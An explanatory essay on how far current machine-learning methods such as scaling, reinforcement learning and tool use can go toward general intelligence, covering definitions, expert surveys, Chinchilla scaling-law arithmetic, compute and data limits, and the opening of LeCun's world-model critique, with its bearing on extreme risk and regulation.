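# How far current machine-learning techniques can go toward general intelligence, and what that means for extreme risk and regulation

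## What the dispute is about and how today's models are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most cognitive work at or above human level across many fields. Several leading AI companies openly aim to build one, as the UK AI Security Institute notes in *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*. They mainly rely on large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and are then trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools.

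Researchers disagree about how far current machine-learning methods can go toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Some expect these methods, with more computation and steady refinement, to reach AGI within a few years. Others think something is missing, and most often name a world model (an internal representation of how an environment works, good enough to predict the results of an action), planning (choosing a sequence of actions by comparing their predicted results) and continual learning (gaining lasting skills from experience after the original training ends).

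How far current techniques can go matters for regulation because of extreme risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, vast economic damage or lasting loss of human control. A government that expects AGI in three years has reason to act differently from one that expects it in thirty. But the link between general intelligence and extreme risk is loose, since a system could be dangerous without being general.

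### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is typically a transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It can have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that set the strength of connections between the network's units. These numbers start out random.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network an enormous body of human writing, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that did come next more probable. The aim is to reduce the network's average error, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the true next token. For a single token, the error is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6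 when *p* is 0.01. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the average error from the model's size, its data and the computation used to train it.

A pretrained network continues whatever text it receives, so it needs further training to become an assistant. One method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Originally, people rated the model's answers, and the training program made the highly rated kind more likely. Developers now rely increasingly on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers instead. The model attempts a coding problem or a proof, the program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, credits this method with much of the recent progress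 in reasoning, coding and computer use. But most of a model's knowledge still comes from pretraining, and the method helps less with open-ended work, where it is hard to tell which action deserved the reward.

The developer then freezes the parameters, so even a long conversation doesn't change them. What the model learns during a task remains available only while it is in the model's input or in notes kept by the surrounding software. This is what people mean when they complain that models lack continual learning.

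Even with frozen parameters, a model's performance depends on how much computation the operator uses for each question. A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers, and each token of that working requires another pass through the network. The operator can also run several attempts and keep the best. Tools can improve performance further. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it (a web search, say, or a test of some code), and the output goes back into the model's text for the next step. A model running in such a loop is called an agent, and developers now use teams of agents, with some proposing answers and others checking them.

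A model's performance can depend a good deal on the tools, context and feedback it is given. Benaich (2026) reports in *State of AI Report 2026* that GLM-5.1's score on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5% when these changed, with its parameters left the same. A 13-point gain without further training is large, though 100 tasks is a small sample.

### What "scaling" has come to mean

In 2020, "scaling" meant keeping the design and the next-token objective and adding parameters, text and computation. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. As late as 2022, Reed and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that a broadly capable agent "can be obtained by scaling data, compute and parameters". *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) quotes that line as the view it opposes, and argues for systems of agents over one monolithic model.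 But developers now routinely build agents, so someone who is optimistic about today's methods could accept most of that argument and remain optimistic.

Growth in effective compute also combines scale with research. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) break its yearly growth into three factors. Hardware gives about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms account for about 45% of that growth, so nearly half of what a chart of effective compute shows as scale is accumulated research, most of it in small increments.

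Many disagreements depend on what counts as scaling. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025), a claim about scaling alone. Evidence that the 2020 recipe would stall has little bearing on the 2026 one. The opposite mistake is to call every new idea scaling once it works, which makes the claim that scaling suffices impossible to disprove. Even optimists differ in how they use the term. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), for example, lists the scaling of models and data separately from better coordination among agents.

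The terms are clearer if "scaling" means increasing model size, data and computation while the method stays broadly the same, and "current techniques" means the combination of pretraining on human data, subsequent reinforcement learning, extra computation at the time of use, and tools. Whether current techniques can reach AGI is an open question, and a much more interesting one than whether pretraining alone can, because no leading developer now relies only on pretraining.

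The boundary is still fuzzy. People would argue about whether a model that updated its own parameters after each day's work was new, since it might use only familiar parts. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every detail, is more clearly outside the boundary.

### What counts as general intelligence

The term AGI also has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it in economic terms as a system that can do most economically valuable work, in many different fields, at least as well as people do. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

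Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) instead take ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a well-tested psychological theory of human cognition. They compare a model with a well-educated adult on each one. Every ability counts for a tenth of the score, so a system that could prove any theorem would gain at most ten points out of 100 for that skill.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford require much less of a system before calling it general. They treat generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. In their view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an unlimited range of tasks.

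In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that AGI had arrived with the language models of the time, because these could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. GPT-4 scored 27% on the ten-ability test, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and its largest remaining gaps were visual processing and continual learning.

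The same thing happened again, with a much more capable model, when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser put the claim to researchers who had used the term long before the companies did. Ben Goertzel, who had been working with Astra, found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading, which rules out any model pretrained on much of the internet. But doing an expert's work faster roughly meets the economic definition of AGI, so Goertzel and OpenAI could both be right under different definitions.

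Forecasts also depend on definitions. When Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to framing, which is a good reason to quote any such date together with the question asked.

### Four questions that people run together

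"Can current AI get to AGI?" combines at least four questions: whether scaling will keep yielding gains, whether those gains will amount to general intelligence, whether dangerous capabilities could come first, and what to assume when writing laws in the meantime.

According to Transformer, most leading researchers expect more data and computation to keep improving frontier models in the immediate future, including many who think this approach will not reach AGI. The longer-term outlook is less certain. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace might hold until at least the end of the decade, but that progress under the current paradigm may "equally" reach its natural limits by then.

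Steady gains do not settle whether the result will be general. Sarma and colleagues treat whether progress will continue and whether current techniques are sufficient as one large disagreement, but they explain the difference well. Progress can continue without leading to general intelligence, which is LeCun's position. Current techniques could also fall short of general intelligence but still lead to it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A model without continual learning might, if it were a good enough researcher, invent a method for it. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who raised this possibility with the publication Transformer, doubts that it will happen soon, while others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

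A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable extreme harm, through misuse or the system's own actions. A system can have one without meeting any of the definitions above. Sarma and colleagues point to cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion as fields where a system well short of AGI could pose serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all tie their extra safeguards to specific capabilities rather than generality.

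Even a complete halt at the frontier would leave this problem open, because running a fixed AI workload keeps getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that its computing cost falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They report that AI has already found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let a local user gain extra privileges. Such a search helps the kernel's maintainers fix flaws, but it would also help attackers if anyone could buy it for the price of a laptop.

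What the law should assume depends only partly on predictions. Two officials can accept the same forecast and still disagree about the law because they weigh a missed danger against a needless restriction differently. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, a position people can hold without believing that AGI is near.

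The technical answer affects what a regulator would have to deal with. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign-policy specialists who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. Forty-six percent expected a few actors and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups, with few answers in between. Brandt and Segal suspect that the split follows beliefs about scaling. If better performance keeps requiring larger budgets, they reason, only a few actors will be able to pay. Their explanation is plausible, and supervising five companies is a very different job from supervising dozens of developers in as many countries.

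### How opinion divides

Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. Scaling maximalists expect current architectures to lead to AGI, with the help of small improvements and AI's own contribution to research, and think it could arrive between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. One example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in January 2026 that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Paradigm-shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but not enough alone. They range from people who see a need for a few targeted inventions and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s to people who expect a radical departure and AGI in the 2050s or later. This group includes LeCun and, at its sceptical end, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Economic sceptics doubt that capability will quickly transform the economy,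 whatever they think of the technology.

The grouping is useful but uneven, because economic scepticism is about a different question and a person can combine it with either of the other positions. The grouping also doesn't show how many people hold each position.

The most quoted figures come from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society. Fortune reported that over three quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, 67% of them mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. They chose which topics to answer, with slightly over 55% answering the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems. The three quarters should therefore be read as a share of those who answered the AGI question,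 not of all 475.

The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample, because someone who thinks AGI needs scale plus one modest invention would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who thinks neural networks are a dead end. The survey is also old for this field, having appeared in March 2025, early in the rise of reasoning models. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic. That result now looks dated, because systems built around language models have since produced a large amount of research mathematics. But many of those proofs went through Lean, a proof checker that is itself a symbolic program, so the respondents were not entirely wrong about the techniques needed.

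A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covers dates rather than methods. Conducted in April and May 2026, it set a strict bar of a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though medians do not combine exactly. Superforecasters, people with strong records on forecasting questions, gave a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

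The same panel probably underestimated near-term progress. It forecast the best model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model's time horizon at 80% success on software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. An error about software tasks may not carry over to a forecast about every desk job, but it suggests that 2050 is a late estimate.

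Some people who are well placed to judge don't take a side. As head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis said in a 2026 podcast interview that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", but he put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. That places him about halfway between those who think scaling is enough and those who think a new paradigm is needed.

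## The case that scaling current methods is enough

People who expect current techniques to reach AGI base their view mainly on past progress. Over several decades, AI methods that could use more computation overtook methods built on human insight. Since 2020, researchers have had formulas that predict how far a language model's average error will fall as developers enlarge the model and train it on more text. If the error keeps falling and each drop keeps bringing new abilities, reaching AGI is mostly a matter of investment and engineering. The weakest parts of the argument are the assumptions that lower error will keep producing new abilities and that the supply of data, chips, power and money can keep growing for long enough.

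### The bitter lesson

The historical half of the argument comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a subject. The chess program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, once programs combined it with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

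Sutton argues that building knowledge into a system improves it in the short term. But computation becomes much cheaper over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, and the hand-built parts then tend to complicate the method and make it harder to scale. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can keep using more computation indefinitely.

This history is at most suggestive evidence about AGI. All four fields have a clear measure of success, such as a won game or a correctly transcribed word, but much of the work people do has none. Progress in those fields also took more than computation. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs came from searching more efficiently. Sutton would probably agree. In a later Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Rich Sutton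 and Khurram Javed*, he said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", as long as these scale with computation. So the lesson favours methods that scale with computation, and today's recipe could be one of them but still be replaced by another.

Sutton doesn't think the lesson supports scaling language models. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people were using the essay that way. Sutton granted that language models can use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but said they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a losing approach that relies heavily on human knowledge.

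Patel answered that developers could start with language models and add the computation for learning from experience. Sutton replied that this is possible in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it. His historical cases support him, but developers have already begun to do what Patel described, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is trial and error on top of a pretrained model. Sutton also has a stake in the answer because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build the alternative, just as Dario Amodei of Anthropic has a stake in the opposite answer.

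### What the scaling laws predict

The other half of the argument is quantitative. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a language model's average error, or loss, follows a power law in model size, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. In a simple power law, each tenfold increase in a given input shrinks the loss by the same factor. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while details such as the network's width and depth mattered little within a wide range. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

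In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. This showed that Kaplan and colleagues had been wrong to advise developers to use most of any extra computation for bigger models. Given ten times the computation, a developer following the older rule would use 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the training tokens, while one following the newer rule would increase both about 3.2 times.

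The DeepMind team tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as it had used for its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on nearly every test.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

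*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra error due to the model's finite size, and B/D^b the extra error due to its finite training data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove. *A* and *B* set how large the terms are, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28.

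For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which add up to a reducible loss of about 0.25. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten shrinks the size term by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, and the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.91, which leaves a reducible loss of about 0.12. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so this halving takes 100 times as much computation. The next halving would multiply the computation by about 100 again.

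| | Size term | Data term | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, published constants | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| Ten times the parameters and data | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| Chinchilla, refitted constants | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters and data | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.069 | 1.89 |

With the published constants, the total loss falls by only about 6%. This means the geometric average probability that the model assigns to the true next token rises from 14.4% to 16.3%, and no amount of scaling could raise it above 18.5%.

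The refitted constants in the table come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The new fit gave *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind team confirmed, and rounding the exponents had made the fit worse. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. With the new constants, scaling removes the reducible loss somewhat faster. If developers split their computation optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss falls in proportion to computation raised to the power −ab/(a + b), so halving that loss takes about 50 times the computation instead of about 90. But the new fit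 also gives a higher floor, *E*, which leaves less loss for scaling to remove.

Both versions are empirical fits. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" because the slope can differ from one regime to another. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revised formula whose prediction errors are mostly smaller than those of the Chinchilla form. The 20-to-1 ratio shows only how to make the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers now train some models on far more tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

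Still, the broad pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, up to today's frontier systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Few other forecasts in AI have lasted as well, which helps to explain why investors have relied on this one.

### From lower error to greater ability

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but its practical value depends on what it can do. The case for scaling therefore also requires that models with lower loss can do more.

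Better prediction may bring greater ability because predicting text accurately sometimes requires competence. If a text sets out an algebra problem and ends with "so the answer is", a model that can't solve the problem has to guess the next token. Most tokens are much easier to predict (the end of a common phrase, for example), so a model's average error combines many easy predictions with a few hard ones. A small fall in the average could therefore conceal a large gain on the hard ones, but it could also come from better guesses about spelling or house style. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers need separate tests to check the assumption that lower error means greater ability.

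Chinchilla's results mostly support the assumption. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Competitive forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that mark more than a year early. But Hoffmann and colleagues report that it did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics (32% against 37%) and formal logic (33.3% against 35.7%). It also did worse on four of a separate set of 62 tasks, including one on mathematical induction and one on logical arguments. Each difference could be noise, but together they suggest that next-token loss was a poor guide to reasoning in particular. The large gains in reasoning later came mainly from reinforcement learning.

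On some tasks, no amount of scale would bring perfect performance. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input and I(X;Y) is how much the input reduces it. A formal proof or a fully specified program has a ceiling of 1. A medical diagnosis with test results missing has a lower ceiling, which more information would raise. The ceiling for creative writing is always below 1, because readers want different things. Majumdar proves that no model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size or design. But the proof depends only on the information in the input, so the same ceiling applies to a human expert given the same prompt. The result limits what scaling can achieve, but it gives no reason to think that scaling will stop short of human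 ability.

Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly as models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers had scored the tests.

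Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row and only a perfect answer counts. If a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 80%, then 90%, then 99%, and its errors are independent, its score on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11%, then 35%, then 90%. The score seems to jump while the underlying skill improves steadily. A researcher who counted correct tokens instead would see no jump.

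Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some apparent jumps are artefacts of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. They give an example that has little to do with model size, in which models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. The disagreement hardly affects the claim that scaling is enough, since models gain the abilities either way, but it matters a good deal for safety. Even if each step improves smoothly, the set of jobs that a model can finish may change abruptly, and evaluators will foresee this only if they have been measuring performance on the individual steps.

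### How the argument runs today

Few optimists now rest their case on pretraining alone, and GPT-4.5 illustrates why. OpenAI discontinued the model even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved in line with the scaling laws. They take this as a sign that more scale may not bring a proportionate economic return. The scaling laws held, but the improvement presumably wasn't worth what the model cost to run.

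Proponents of scaling now argue that the same pattern repeats whenever developers find something new to scale. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training, often built around reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks, have started to use more computation than general pretraining. Models also now spend far more computation on each question. The best evidence that this works comes from mathematics, where AI systems have constructed a finite-time blowup proof for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and proposed a proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. Results like these make it hard to argue that such systems only repeat their training data.

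Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level models within one to two years belongs to this version of the argument. So does *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which growing computation yields agents good enough at coding and research to speed up work on their own successors. Genewein and colleagues, who take the same trends seriously, group it with forecasts that extend the past decade's growth and "sound like science-fiction", but they don't mean this as an objection. The scenario depends less on scaling than it may seem to, because it relies on recursive self-improvement to supply whatever current techniques lack.

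The claim that scaling current methods is "enough" leaves unclear how much those methods may change. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that current methods, unchanged, will not reach human-level AGI. But they count continual learning and much longer working memory as evolutions of the current paradigm, because many researchers are already working on them with frontier models. An optimist could therefore accept the consensus and still expect fairly smooth progress to human-level AGI.

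Another doubt is whether the successes in mathematics will carry over to other work. Extra computation at the time of use helps so much in mathematics because a program can check the proofs. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one valid proof is 63% with 100 attempts and 99% with 500. A proof checker can then easily pick out the valid one. Without a checker, somebody has to find the one good answer among hundreds of bad ones, and much of the benefit disappears. Reinforcement learning also depends on checking. Bengio and colleagues report that, as of February 2026, most of the evidence on reasoning techniques came from mathematics and programming, and that experts disagreed about how far the gains would extend.

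The early growth in computation for reinforcement learning may also have been a one-off. When reinforcement learning used a small share of a developer's computation, the developer could multiply that share by moving chips from other work. Redwood Research warned in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that progress might slow once reinforcement learning had caught up with the computation available. If reinforcement learning now uses more computation than pretraining, it is close to that point, after which it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total computation.

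### Chips, power and money

The usual measure of that total is effective computation, which grows roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, the hundredfold step in the worked example takes two years. If spending stopped growing, improvements in hardware (1.5 times a year) and algorithms (three times a year) would still multiply effective computation by 4.5 each year, and the same step would take about three years. If only hardware improved, it would take more than eleven years.

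Spending looks like the first of these to reach its limit. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of current frontier training runs at around $500 million and project $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. If the cost of a run grew 2.5 times a year from $500 million, it would reach about $50 billion in five years and nearly $5 trillion in ten. No company could pay the ten-year cost unless an economic transformation were already under way. Slower growth in spending would probably also slow algorithmic progress, because AI companies use most of their computation for research and development, and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments.

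The analyses that Bengio and colleagues review suggest that computation per frontier model could keep growing at current rates until about 2030 without a fundamental shortage of chip-making capacity or energy, although experts disagree about what happens afterwards. In May 2025, Redwood Research expected growth in computation to slow around 2029, for lack of either investment or chip factories. It estimated that machine-learning chips already took up about 15% of factory capacity, so their production could double fewer than three times before existing factories made nothing else. It expected AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years after growth in computation did. Genewein and colleagues add an engineering limit, which is that moving data between chips and memory can take more time than calculation as models grow.

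If growth in effective computation slows, the effect on progress will depend on how ability responds to effective computation, and nobody knows this well. Genewein and colleagues describe two cases. In the first, each equal gain in ability requires multiplying effective computation by the same factor, so even exponential growth in computation produces only steady progress, and progress would fade once that growth stopped being exponential. In the second, ability grows in proportion to effective computation, so progress so far has been exponential and would continue at a good pace even if computation grew more slowly. The scaling law for loss resembles the first case, while the recent results in mathematics look more like the second.

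### The stock of text and what might replace it

Data is a more immediate problem than chips. The tenfold step in the worked example needs 14 trillion training tokens, and Bengio and colleagues put the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at roughly 10 trillion, a limit that training sets were already approaching. The step after that would need 140 trillion. If developers stopped at 10 trillion tokens and enlarged only the model, the data term would stay at 0.094 by the published constants. Even an infinitely large model would therefore have a reducible loss only slightly below the 0.124 of the tenfold step.

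Developers can extend the supply of training data by repeating text, accepting lower quality or adding other media. Video could supply a hundred to a thousand times as many tokens as high-quality text, although a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph. They have probably done much of this already. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study that Patel published, mentions hundreds of trillions of tokens for today's large models. If that is right, most of the data used to train frontier models must be something other than unrepeated, high-quality public text.

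Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, is the most promising substitute. Training repeatedly on unselected model output leads to a plateau and even degeneration, but Genewein and colleagues describe a better method. The model uses extra computation to search for good answers, a selection step keeps the best ones, and developers train the next model to produce such answers directly. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, reached superhuman play through this kind of loop. The method works best where a program can check the answers, so it is most useful in the same fields as reinforcement learning.

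Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his co-founder, argues in the same Sequoia Capital interview that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good, so the method can grow only as fast as the supply of human experts. The interviewer offered self-driving cars as a counterexample, since many newer companies trained their systems primarily in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had built those simulators and probably corrected them several times. He makes a fair point about cost, but he also concedes that the method works wherever a problem is valuable enough to justify a team of engineers, which includes much of the economy.

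Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress but not stop it. It considers, for example, the possibility that developers might need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect.

### How much of the progress is really better data

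The threefold yearly gain from algorithms is the least certain part of effective computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might come from better data, and that a few changes whose benefits increase with scale might account for much of the measured gain. If so, what is called algorithmic progress depends on data, which may run short, and on scale itself.

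*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly published training recipe (the network's design and training settings) and one public collection of text, then trained small models from scratch using combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The collections ran from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and used much more sophisticated filtering. Because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, the researchers used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and calculated how much less computation a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

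At the largest budget, 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements looked largely independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. But replacing both at once gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years, less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

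This is good evidence that data accounted for most of the improvement in small models, but it is much weaker evidence about large ones. The biggest runs used about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's computation. Much of the research on model design went into keeping training stable and affordable at very large scale. The experimenters think this was the research's main contribution, and a small run can't reveal it. Careful filtering probably also matters more for a small model, because it has less capacity to spare for low-quality data.

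The choice of tests matters too. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which made a similar argument a year earlier, contrasts Llama 2, trained mostly on ordinary web pages, with the newer Qwen3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 would probably do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Some of the measured gain from better data therefore comes from a closer match between what models are trained on and what people choose to measure.

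If the finding holds at the frontier, it is a problem for the scaling argument. Most of the datasets in the study are selections from the same web crawl, so each year's gain came from choosing more carefully from a fixed stock of text, which can't go on forever. The experimenters didn't test synthetic data. They think pretraining progress would stall if its benefits turned out to be limited, though they see no particular reason to expect this. They also relay a point in the optimists' favour from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that past improvements in training data look like work automated researchers could do by training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever selection gives the best model.

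## LeCun's case that machines need a learned model of the world

Yann LeCun accepts that language models are useful, but he thinks they will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they get. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and in November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company, AMI Labs. He thinks language models lack a world model. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he argued that a system without a world model cannot predict the consequences of its actions, which might be dangerous.

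LeCun didn't originate the idea of giving machines a world model. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world-model projects to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. LeCun's position is distinctive because he thinks the language-model recipe can't produce a good world model, and he has a specific design for a system that could learn one from video. He makes four main arguments against the current recipe, and the best known is probably the weakest.

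### Compounding errors

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In May 2023 LeCun argued in a LinkedIn post that this makes such models "exponentially diverging and doomed". If each token has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. For *e* = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

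The algebra is correct, but it assumes that every token is equally risky and that errors are independent. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject both assumptions. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. Most of the rest follow from grammar or from what the text has just established, and a slip there (an odd synonym, say) rarely matters. They propose this formula instead:

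P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here *k* is the number of key tokens, e_key is their error rate and e_non is the much lower error rate of the other tokens. The chance that a 100-token answer is right is 37% if every token has a 1% error rate, but 91% if only nine key tokens have that rate and errors elsewhere are negligible.

That example makes the reply look stronger than it is. If the model still averages one error per hundred tokens, but all its errors fall on the nine key tokens, each key token has an 11% error rate and the answer is right only 35% of the time. If key tokens remain 9% of the text at any length, accuracy still decays exponentially. So the reply depends on *k* growing more slowly than *n*, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. They reason that even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. That is plausible, but they acknowledge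 that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on a single test.

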